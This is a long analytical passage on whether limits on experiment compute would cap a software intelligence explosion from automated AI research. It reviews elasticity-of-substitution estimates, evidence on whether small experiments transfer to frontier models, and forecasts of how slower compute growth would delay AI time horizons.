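K is experiment compute, L is research labour and Y is the pace of software progress. All three equal 1 today, so a Y of 5 means progress is five times as fast as now. The weight a sets how much compute matters at today's levels of compute and labour. If a is 0.5, 1% more of either raises the pace by about 0.5%. σ is the elasticity of substitution, and ρ is another way of expressing it that simplifies the algebra.

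When σ is above 1, ρ is positive and the inputs are substitutes, so more labour can keep raising the pace even if compute never grows. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the inputs are complements, so adding a lot of one helps little without more of the other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^a × L^(1 − a). Extra labour then always helps, but less and less. With a at 0.5 and compute fixed, a hundred times the labour makes progress ten times as fast.

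Complements put a ceiling on the speedup. If K stays at 1 and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. A million times the labour at a ρ of −0.4 gives 0.004. With unlimited labour, only the compute term remains:

Y → [a × 1 + 0]^(1/ρ) = a^(1/ρ)

The table uses an a of 0.5. Its 900-fold column is the increase in labour that Davidson and Houlden assume for full automation.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 900 times | With unlimited labour |
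|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 30 | no ceiling |
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 4.6 | 300 | no ceiling |

Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of the initial speedup is eightfold, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.25. A much lower ρ would mean a smaller speedup.

The ceiling is also sensitive to a, which gets less attention than ρ. A company that spends efficiently divides its budget among inputs in proportion to what each contributes, so compute's share of the research budget is an estimate of a. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts that share at 59–75% for a leading AI company. If a is two thirds rather than one half, the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6 at a ρ of −0.2, and from 5.7 to 2.8 at −0.4.

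Even the Cobb-Douglas case then looks worse for a software feedback loop. Without more compute, the loop gets only the labour part of the returns to research, so r falls to a third of its value. All the essay's central estimates of r drop below 1, and progress would gradually slow after the initial speedup. Davidson and Houlden lowered their estimate much less to account for fixed experiment compute, from 4 to 3.

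### Estimates from four AI companies

Sceptics at first borrowed their estimates from other industries. In a passage quoted by Forethought, Epoch AI used an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7 for American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4. It argued that an elasticity that low would end a software-driven acceleration before software became ten times as efficient. According to Tadepalli, models of AI-driven growth mostly use elasticities of 0.5 to 0.67 between tasks, and these values also come from the wider economy. Applied to labour and experiment compute, they would limit the gain from adding labour alone to two- to fourfold.

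Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate from AI companies themselves. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace labour with compute will buy much more compute per employee:

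growth in log(compute per employee) = σ × growth in log(wage / price of compute)

Two ways of estimating σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, gave opposite answers, and the same facts can support both. In an invented example, the price of compute halves while wages stay the same, and a company responds by using six times as much compute per researcher. Labour has become twice as expensive relative to compute, and six is about 2^2.58, so σ is about 2.58, which makes labour and compute look like strong substitutes.

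Now suppose that the company's largest training runs also became six times as large, and that a useful experiment has to grow with them. Each experiment costs three times as much as before, because it needs six times the compute at half the price. Yet the company still runs the same number of experiments per researcher. It has not replaced any experiments with labour, so σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu's results were almost the same as in this example. Their baseline model, which counts raw compute, gave a σ of 2.58. Their alternative, which counts experiments near the size of the largest training runs, gave −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

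They conclude that if σ really is below 1, software progress could keep accelerating at fixed compute only if each advance made the next proportional advance easier to find. In that case, human researchers alone would already be producing an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible.

The data are too limited to choose between the two models. None of the four companies published its experiment compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that each used a third as much compute for research as for training every year. They took this ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, so the ratio may be far too low. This would not matter if the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, but both estimates could be wrong if companies changed how much they experimented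 relative to training.

This weakens the result of zero more than the other result. With a fixed ratio, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes, so the data include no cases of companies running more or fewer of them as prices changed. The wages and headcounts are also uncertain, because many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites, and the headcounts include people who do no research.

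The baseline estimate of σ falls to 1.5 when Whitfill and Wu use only the years since 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. A σ of 0.89 makes labour and compute just barely complements. With a at 0.5, the ceiling on the pace of research would be more than 300 times today's.

There is one statistical reason to prefer the model with large experiments. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely. In the later paper they co-wrote with Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu call their earlier findings inconclusive.

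### Davidson's case for a high ceiling

Forethought's Tom Davidson thinks estimates from manufacturing overstate how much compute would limit AI research. His best guess is that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at 32 or higher when a is 0.5.

Some of his reasons concern the estimates. Economists typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, while automation would change the ratio of labour to compute by several orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range. The estimates also describe what happens when a factory hires more workers of the same kind, whereas automated researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. The median guess among eight human AI researchers was that a company would progress six times as fast with researchers who all matched its best employee as with researchers who all matched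 its median employee. This suggests ability matters a great deal, though eight guesses are weak evidence.

Studies covering longer periods find that labour and capital replace each other more easily, and the Cobb-Douglas function fits long-run economic growth well. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that businesses need time to invent ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. A factory might take years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. This is plausible for planning and analysis, but less so where researchers must run long experiments to learn whether a new way of working is effective.

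Davidson's most important argument is that research needs experiments, and needs compute only to run them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Software progress would increase both inputs, research labour and experiments, so the formula's ceiling, which assumes that one of them is fixed, would no longer apply.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the scale of the largest training runs count. Better algorithms make the largest models more capable too, so they don't let a company run more experiments close to the frontier. Davidson replies that such experiments have become scarcer over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Software progress didn't slow, as it should have if these experiments were the bottleneck.

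That reply is good evidence against a σ of zero, but researchers in those years could also experiment at ever larger scales, which they could not do with fixed compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

Davidson also points out that AI can improve in many ways, and developers can choose whichever needs the least compute. They might collect better data, build better tools for agents or learn more from small experiments. A compute shortage stops progress only if it blocks every way of improving AI.

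Finally, he argues that low ceilings are implausible in themselves. When he asked AI researchers what they could do with abundant labour, their ideas included stopping bad experiments early and optimising every part of the software. He finds it hard to believe that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than thirtyfold. But he derives ρ from this opinion about the ceiling, so it isn't separate evidence that the ceiling is high. He accepts that a sceptic could simply believe the ceiling is low.

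According to Davidson, it makes little difference early on whether ρ is −0.2 or 0. But by the table above, 900 times the labour would make progress 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 30 times as fast if it is 0. Fitting ten years of AI progress into one takes a twentyfold speedup by Davidson and Houlden's figures, so the value of ρ could determine whether that happens.

### Whether today's balance is a good starting point

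The formula sets labour and compute to 1 today, and setting a to 0.5 assumes that they matter equally at that point. Critics of low ceilings object that nothing makes today special. Imagine a company that has all of OpenAI's chips but only one researcher, who thinks at a tenth of normal speed. An economist there could set both inputs to 1, use a ρ of −0.4 and conclude that adding researchers could never speed up progress more than 5.7-fold. But OpenAI obviously makes progress far more than 5.7 times as fast as that company would.

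The formula also works in the other direction, so a ceiling on what labour can do without more compute implies one on what compute can do without more labour. By a rough estimate, compute for AI experiments grew by eight orders of magnitude between 2012 and 2025, while research labour grew by three or four. Suppose the two were balanced in 2012 and compute then grew 10,000 times as much as labour. At a ρ of −0.4, the share of the research budget that should now go to compute is:

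10,000^−0.4 / (10,000^−0.4 + 1) = 0.025 / 1.025 ≈ 2.5%

Chips should have become so plentiful that buying more was nearly pointless. Instead, AI companies spend more on compute than on researchers.

One defence of starting from today's balance of compute and labour is that it isn't arbitrary. Companies pay enormous salaries for the best researchers, and those researchers keep asking for more compute, so both inputs are valuable at the margin. That would not be true at the company with one slow researcher. This defence justifies the starting point, but it doesn't explain how compute could grow so much faster than labour without losing its value.

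Counting large experiments instead of raw compute explains why companies keep buying more chips. Training runs have grown so much that the number of experiments near the frontier has probably stayed level or fallen slightly. Companies would then need more and more chips just to keep running the same number of experiments, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model. The objection is therefore strong against a low elasticity between labour and raw compute, but much weaker against a low elasticity between labour and large experiments.

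### Three companies with the same compute

In a thought experiment about the same question, three companies have the same total compute (10 million years of H100 time) but very different amounts of research labour.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Typical of a leading AI company that has hired quickly | As good as the world's 100 best |
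| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The automated company represents AI researchers that think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of thinking in one year. Most people would expect the slow company to achieve far less than the normal one, perhaps less than a tenth as much. The argument is that if having less labour slows research that much, the automated company's extra labour should let it achieve at least ten times as much as the normal one, and perhaps twenty times. Otherwise, extra labour would have to stop helping at almost exactly the level of today's human researchers, which would be a strange coincidence.

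However, a low elasticity implies exactly this coincidence. Measured only in years of researchers' time, the slow company has about 1/260 of the normal company's labour and the automated company has 2,500 times as much. If ρ is −0.4 and a is 0.5, the slow company achieves about 1/60 as much as the normal one because it is short of labour, while the automated company achieves only five times as much because it is short of compute.

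The normal company could be near the turning point because companies choose how much to spend on each input, and they stop hiring when another chip would help more than another researcher. This would explain the number of researchers but not their speed or ability. No company can hire people who think 50 times as fast, so there is no reason for the benefits of speed to run out at the human level.

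The comparison with the slow company is unfair in one respect. It has 625,000 chips for each researcher but no methods for using that many, and its one week is too short for a large training run. A company that had always worked under these conditions would have automated its experiments and learned to train models faster. Such a company might do much better, but nobody has the experience to judge how much.

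Duplicated work could also shrink the automated company's advantage. If output grows only with the number of researchers to the power of 0.4, a harsh but not absurd assumption, fifty times as many researchers are worth about five times as many:

50^0.4 ≈ 4.8

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that limits on doing research in parallel may matter much more after automation. In the past, methods of dividing up research mostly improved fast enough to use the people and equipment available. Teams of AI agents are one such method, but automation could increase the supply of research labour faster than anyone learns to coordinate it.

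The thought experiment is useful because people who expect a low ceiling on the gains from more labour have to explain why extra labour would suddenly stop helping. But the tenfold figure is a guess, because no company like the one imagined has ever existed.

### Which bottlenecks concern compute

A shortage of chips could hold back automated research in other ways besides limiting experiments. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues list five inputs that might become bottlenecks: human labour, data and three kinds of compute.

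- **Experiment compute** is a bottleneck if more capable AI can't make good use of its abilities without running more tests. This is what σ measures here.
- **Inference compute** limits how many automated researchers a developer can run and how long each can think.
- **Training compute** limits how capable the next model can be, however good the algorithms are. It could also limit the algorithms themselves, if some of them only pay off in larger training runs.

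Software progress directly eases a shortage of inference or training compute. It eases a shortage of experiment compute only if researchers can learn what they need from experiments that don't have to get bigger as the largest models do.

Coding agents and experiments also need the same chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. If that share keeps growing, agents will eventually take chips from the experiments they are supposed to improve.

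This competition makes automated research more sensitive to compute in one respect. Suppose a company loses four fifths of its compute, and the Cobb-Douglas function applies with an a of 0.5. If people do the research, the company keeps all its researchers, and progress slows by a factor of 5^0.5, or about 2.2. If AI does the research, the company also loses four fifths of its researchers, and progress slows by a factor of five, or somewhat less if the lost copies were mostly duplicating one another's work.

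Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the right formula for combining people, AI and experiments, because the formula depends on how much research benefits from extra intelligence and on how AI differs from people. They would rather measure directly how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable. This measurement would show how strong the feedback loop is now, but forecasting when the loop will weaken still requires some idea of σ.

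### What AI agents do with limited compute

A few experiments from 2026 have begun to test whether AI labour can save compute. *TasteVal* (2026) measured how efficiently AI researchers use compute when they think more or less about their experiments. Claude Opus 5.0 became more efficient at every step from low effort to the most intensive setting. The last step raised efficiency by a factor of 1.38 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 2.18), but it also raised total costs by 53%. More thinking therefore seems to replace some experiment compute, though at the highest setting it may cost more than it saves.

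*MLS-Bench* (2026) found that five agents generally got worse results when they could divide a fixed compute budget among experiments of different sizes than when they had less choice, apparently because they lacked the judgement to pick informative experiments. Choosing better experiments is one of the main ways labour is supposed to make up for scarce compute, so agents like these would be poor substitutes for compute.

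Current AI research agents would not benefit much from extra compute. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reran eight research tasks on much more powerful chips and found no consistent improvement. It concludes that the agents were limited by their ability to design experiments rather than by compute. We can infer little from these results about what excellent automated researchers could do with the same hardware.

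Agents could also save compute by wasting less of it. In *ComputeWise* (2026), research agents working without help took a median of 1.44 times as long as an efficient schedule to reach a supported answer on the same simulated chip. Eliminating that waste would give a developer a one-time gain equal to less than five months of compute growth at 2.6-fold a year. Typical waste is probably smaller, because the test used nine tasks on which agents kept wasting time.

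### How to measure the elasticity

The most direct test would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and measure each team's progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but note that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI agents for the labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

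The survey could estimate a well, by comparing the value of extra compute with that of extra researchers, but it would be a poor way to estimate σ. With a at 0.5, doubling the labour makes progress 1.38 times as fast if ρ is −0.4 and 1.41 times as fast if ρ is 0. No manager could tell these speeds apart, even though adding labour can never make progress more than 5.7 times as fast if ρ is −0.4, and has no such limit if ρ is 0.

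A useful experiment therefore has to change the inputs by large factors. Suppose a developer gives some teams of AI agents a tenth of the usual experiment compute and gradually increases their labour until they match the other teams. The amount they need depends heavily on σ:

| σ | Labour needed to make up for a tenfold cut in experiment compute |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.5 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much |
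| 0.83 | about 80 times as much |
| 0.71 | no amount is enough |

At a σ of 0.71, no amount of extra labour can make up for a tenfold cut in compute, because even unlimited labour would make progress only 5.7 times as fast. No developer could hire 80 times as many people for a test, but a large one could run 80 times as many agents for a few weeks.

The experiment would also have to test the teams' discoveries in a large training run, which few organisations could afford. Without that test, it would only measure how well labour replaces compute in small-scale research, and the result might be much too optimistic. A developer would have to repeat the experiment with each new generation of models, because agents that are bad at choosing experiments would make σ look lower than it will be once they improve.

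## Whether small experiments are enough to improve frontier models

Extra research labour can make up for scarce compute only if researchers can improve the largest models by experimenting on much smaller ones. They already do this routinely, and many of their findings carry over. But some of the most valuable methods show little benefit in small runs, and some that look good in small runs fail in large ones.

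### How small runs predict large ones

Researchers train models of several sizes, measure each model's loss (its error in predicting text), and fit a curve to the results. A common form of this curve, known as a scaling law, is:

loss = e + A / N^x + B / D^y

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and e is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The other constants come from the fit. To compare two training methods, researchers fit a curve to each and extend both curves to the size they want to train.

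Small training runs take little compute because compute grows with the square of model size when data grows in proportion to model size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, calculate that training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 1,024 models with 34 million each.

Many researchers had found such small runs unreliable, and Lourie and colleagues blame poor tuning for much of the trouble. Small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate. At 4 million parameters, about 8% of random settings came close to the best result, compared with 28% at 134 million. When the team tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they could not fit a reliable scaling law. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

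Researchers can also find good settings on small models and use them on large ones. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, describes a way to set up networks so that the best learning rate doesn't change as they get wider. Tests have confirmed that it works, though some network designs cause problems.

Even well-tuned curves become unreliable when researchers extend them too far. Lourie and colleagues' curves stayed reliable over about a tenfold range of model size. Beyond that, a comparison between two methods depends mostly on e, which small runs can't estimate precisely.

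Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on the question of where to put normalization layers in the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. The field took nearly three years to settle this question. They reached the accepted answer with a handful of billion-parameter runs, but they had to use judgement. When they let e differ between the two designs, the worse design seemed to overtake the better one at sizes they had not tested. Knowing the right answer in advance may have made that result easier to dismiss.

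### When small results mislead

Small experiments can fail to show the value of a method that solves a problem only large models have. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a model needs. It seemed to offer little when researchers introduced it in 2019, because they tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare. According to a guest essay published by Epoch AI, it became crucial as models grew.

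Other methods work only on a model that is already fairly capable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that training on human feedback and training models to reason would have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. In such cases, small runs don't produce a trend that researchers can extrapolate to larger models.

Sometimes a method that improves a small model makes a larger one worse. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of training algorithms, warns that a method that improves a model with 100 million parameters may not improve one with 7 billion. One reason is that larger datasets change how much the early and late parts of training matter. A developer that relied only on small runs could therefore make its next frontier model worse.

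### Where past software progress came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt to measure how much of software progress depends on scale. They wanted to explain an estimate that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the parts of a small modern Transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed each time to reach the same loss. Most of the newer parts had improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two.

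They then trained three designs at a range of sizes: the modern Transformer, a Transformer without most of the improvements made since 2017, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the kind of model that Transformers replaced. The older Transformer needed more compute than the modern one by about the same factor at every size. The LSTM fell further behind as the models improved, needing 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

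Gundlach and colleagues also calculated the effect of correcting a mistake in the first scaling laws. Those laws, published in 2020, led developers to train models that were too large on too little data. The "Chinchilla" study corrected this in 2022, and the correction saves more compute as training runs grow. Extending all these results to the largest runs of 2023 gives:

| Source of the gain | Gain in training efficiency |
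|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with Transformers | 352-fold |
| Balancing model size and data correctly | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The two gains that depend on scale account for 3.1 of the 3.5 orders of magnitude, or 88%. The Transformer alone accounts for 72%. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, attributed only about 20% to the Transformer, but noted that this share would be too low if the Transformer also made additional compute more useful.

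### If training runs stop growing

These results suggest that some of what forecasters count as software progress comes from growing compute. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer that trains the same kind of Transformer every year, each time with 4.1 times as much compute as the year before. Measured against an LSTM, the developer's software seems to improve by 63% a year, even though its algorithm hasn't changed.

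A 63% gain from 4.1 times the compute means that the Transformer's advantage grows roughly with compute to the power of 0.35. That makes it possible to estimate the effect of a slowdown:

4.1^0.35 ≈ 1.63

1.5^0.35 ≈ 1.15

If training compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the apparent improvement would fall from 63% to 15%, and it would disappear if training runs stopped growing. If the illustrative threefold yearly software progress includes this 63%, the rest is 3 / 1.63 = 1.84-fold. The slower compute growth would then reduce the total to about 1.84 × 1.15 = 2.1-fold a year, even if researchers kept making discoveries at the same rate. This assumes that progress today depends on scale as much as it did up to 2023, which nobody has shown.

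Gundlach and colleagues add that scarce compute could also lead researchers to overlook discoveries, because a method that becomes very useful at scale may look modest in a small test. Their experiments give some reason for optimism, however. The modern Transformer was already about eight times as efficient as the LSTM in very small runs, though later refinements contributed to that advantage. Small tests would have shown that the Transformer was better, while greatly underestimating its advantage at scale.

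The Chinchilla correction is a harder case. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that the correction took years because the mistake mattered little until training runs were huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs. But researchers later traced much of the mistake to how the original small experiments counted parameters and chose settings, so better small experiments might have prevented it.

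### Replies and newer evidence

Epoch AI mainly objects that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from tiny experiments across about five orders of magnitude of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in scaling by 25% either way, the two scale-dependent changes still explained most of the gain. But they acknowledge that more thorough tuning could narrow the gap between LSTMs and Transformers. This is a serious concern because, according to Lourie and colleagues' results, models this small need the most tuning.

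Better data is a rival explanation for fast software progress, and Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025 and trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for newer model designs. The two gains were mostly independent.

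If data drives most progress, a limit on the size of training runs might matter less than Gundlach and colleagues imply. Epoch AI points out that AI improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than scale does. But Patel and Han's runs were also very small. Small models benefit a lot from careful filtering because they have little capacity, whereas large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many improvements in model design are also meant to keep very large training runs stable, so small runs can't show their value.

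Epoch AI concludes that existing estimates of the returns to software research (r) are probably too high, because some of the gains attributed to researchers came from larger training runs. It estimates about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year, near the bottom of Davidson's range of 10–40%.

### What AI researchers have said

In interviews from 2024, before reasoning models were widespread, AI researchers already considered compute a likely limit on automated research. The eight researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D* all expected automation over the next five years to focus on work such as coding and debugging. One possible obstacle was the compute that agents would need, particularly if they ran their own experiments. Owen left open how much compute bottlenecks would stop faster work on individual tasks from speeding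 up whole projects.

The five researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) considered a more extreme case in interviews from March 2024. They imagined their companies with 900 times the research labour, and most of them named the time that experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute. The interviewers also asked how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if AI ran experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible:

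| Researcher | Overall progress with 900 times the labour | Gain from smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' worth in 2 years | 5% |
| 2 | 5 years' worth in 18 months | More than from fixing all bugs (1.5–2 times) |
| 3 | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 10 times |
| 4 | 3 years' worth in about 4 months | "Massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 years' worth in 1 year | 15–20% |

The two researchers who expected the most from smaller experiments also expected the fastest progress overall. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but it makes sense that someone who trusts small experiments would worry less about compute. The scenario also favored fast progress, since compute kept growing at its usual rate and the AI researchers did not take any chips from experiments. Progress would be harder if compute growth slowed.

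Later testimony supports the more cautious researchers. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

### The case for small experiments

Some findings from small experiments transfer to larger models, so developers don't have to start again with every larger model. They still use Transformers and other methods that researchers first tested on far smaller models. The Muon optimizer, for example, came from a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and developers later used it for the much larger GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

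An experiment that is small for a leading developer can still be very large in absolute terms. If the largest training run takes 10²⁷ FLOP, an experiment at 1% of that scale takes 10²⁵, about 30 times the 3 × 10²³ used to train GPT-3. The guest essay for Epoch AI suggests that skilled researchers can probably learn enough from intermediate-size experiments to find methods that depend on scale.

A lot of useful work doesn't require a new frontier training run. Engineers can use a finished model to test faster ways of serving it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that these gains have a ceiling, because no developer can use more than 100% of a chip. Reinforcement learning starts from a trained model, so researchers can try new tasks and rewards without repeating the earlier training. One of Forethought's interviewees thought a shortage of talent limited this kind of work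 more than a shortage of compute did.

Data may be the most promising area. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could improve data simply by training models on different versions and comparing the results. But Lourie and colleagues warn that their method doesn't work for data. Models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities only if they learned from the same data, so researchers who change the data have to rely on other tests, whose results are harder to extrapolate to a larger scale.

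### What a hundred small runs are worth

For the compute of one frontier run, a developer can do 100 runs at 1% of its scale. Suppose each tests a different idea, and ten of the ideas make training 10% more efficient at that scale. If the developer uses all ten in its next frontier run, the result depends on how many transfer:

| What happens at full scale | Training efficiency, compared with before |
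|---|---|
| All ten ideas transfer | 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times |
| Five transfer and five do nothing | 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.6 times |
| Two transfer and eight do nothing | 1.1² ≈ 1.2 times |
| Five transfer and five reduce efficiency by 10% | 1.1⁵ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.95 times |

In the last case, the developer would have been better off changing nothing. To avoid this, it could first test each of the ten ideas at 10% of frontier scale, which would use as much compute as another frontier run. If these tests identified the five good ideas, the developer would have used two frontier runs' worth of compute to become 1.6 times as efficient.

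Every later run of the same size would then need 38% less compute, so after five or six runs the developer would have saved as much compute as it used for testing. If its researchers could tell without further tests which five ideas would transfer, they could skip the second round and reach that point after about three runs. This would halve the compute needed for the same discovery, and automated researchers might have the judgement to do it.

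The real gain would be smaller because improvements overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested, efficiency rose 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold they would have got by multiplying the separate gains.

A compute slowdown need not reduce the number of experiments near frontier scale. Forethought gives a simple formula for how many runs at 1% of frontier scale a developer could afford:

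number of runs = 100 × total compute / compute for one frontier run

If total compute and the size of frontier runs both grow 1.5-fold a year, the number of frontier-size runs that researchers can do stays the same. It falls only if the largest runs grow faster than total compute, as they have in recent years. However, researchers would reach new scales more slowly, so they would also wait longer for any methods that work only at those scales.

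### Aiming at a smaller model

Under the formula, researchers could also run more experiments near full scale by making the full-scale run smaller. One proposal in the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* is that automated researchers could aim for a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, even if they had enough compute for one a thousand times larger. An experiment at 1% of full scale would then take only 10²³ FLOP, so the same compute would allow a thousand times as many.

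The developer would give up three orders of magnitude of training compute. The proposal equates this to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. At the illustrative threefold a year, or 0.48 orders of magnitude, it would be 6.3 years. To make up the loss within a year and still achieve that year's normal progress, software would have to improve much faster:

required speedup = (3 + 0.48) / 0.48 ≈ 7.3 times

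That is just below Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of an eightfold speedup from full automation. The extra experiments might raise the speedup further, but the developer would lose access to methods that work only in larger models. A critic in the same discussion doubts that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 could have led to reasoning models. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses far more compute than training GPT-2 did, so the loss would probably be less severe, but nobody knows which future methods will need even larger runs.

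The developer could limit the loss by later using its best methods in a full-size run, though it would again have to find out which ones transfer. It could also choose a less extreme target, such as a frontier run one tenth the size. It could then do ten times as many experiments near full scale, and software would have to improve only about 3.1 times as fast as before to make up the loss in a year.

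## How much faster research must go to offset slower compute growth

If compute growth fell from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year, software progress would have to be about 1.9 times as fast as it is now for AI to keep improving at its current rate. Most forecasters expect full automation of AI research to produce at least that large a speedup. The faster pace would be harder to sustain than to reach, because experiments would become scarcer and ideas harder to find.

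### Keeping effective compute on trend

In the worked example, compute grows fourfold a year and software threefold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. If compute grows only 1.5-fold, software has to supply the rest:

required software progress = 12 / 1.5 = 8-fold a year

required research speedup = log 8 / log 3 ≈ 1.9

The speedup is a ratio of logarithms because it compares how long the same improvement takes at two different rates. If software improves eightfold a year instead of threefold, a threefold improvement takes just over six months instead of twelve.

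The required speedup depends on how fast software is already improving. If it improves sixfold a year, a speedup of 1.5 would be enough. At twofold a year, the speedup would have to be 2.4, because the same shortfall in compute growth is larger relative to existing software progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that the compute needed to match GPT-2's training loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the required speedup is 2. The rate excludes improvements made to models after their main training run. Epoch AI warns that estimates of software progress could change by close to a factor of ten if some of their assumptions were relaxed.

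### If only compute drives research

This sum leaves out the experiments that slower compute growth would prevent. Whitfill and colleagues worked out the extreme case, in which extra labour can't make up for any of them. Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is software efficiency, C is training compute and E is experiment compute. F converts effective compute into the length of task AI can complete. β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. The model has no term for researchers, whether human or AI.

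In this model, when experiment compute grows at a steady rate, software eventually grows steadily too, at λ/β times that rate on a logarithmic scale. Time horizons and OpenAI's research and training compute both grew steadily up to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues conclude from this that the two growth rates are proportional. If compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, time horizons take twice as long to double.

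Part of this was tested on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. Ten times the compute increased the time horizon about 2.8-fold, and the relationship was similar in both families across about four orders of magnitude, though it weakened somewhat for the largest models.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projection, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If the weakening in the largest models is real, even 50% reliability on week-long tasks would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

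Those dates are too late because they assume that time horizons double every seven months, and they have recently doubled about every four months. The proportional rule also works with the faster trend. Suppose today's best model succeeds at day-long tasks 50% of the time, horizons double every 131 days, and compute growth falls from fourfold to 1.5-fold at the end of 2028. AI would reach that success rate on month-long tasks in mid-2028, before the slowdown. It would reach it on year-long tasks in autumn 2031 instead of autumn 2029, because each doubling after 2028 would take about 450 days.

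The model assumes that no software intelligence explosion occurs, which Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge is contestable. At the AI Engineer conference in 2025, Becker called proportional growth a reasonable business-as-usual model only as long as software progress has not begun to accelerate itself. When the team added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth still cut the growth of time horizons by about 45%. But they assumed that staff would grow 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's had, and automated labour could grow much faster. Their forecast is therefore a good measure of the slowdown that faster research would have to offset, but not of whether automated researchers could offset it.

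### From research speedup to labour uplift

Ryan Greenblatt proposed a simple rule for adding labour in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

research speedup = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45

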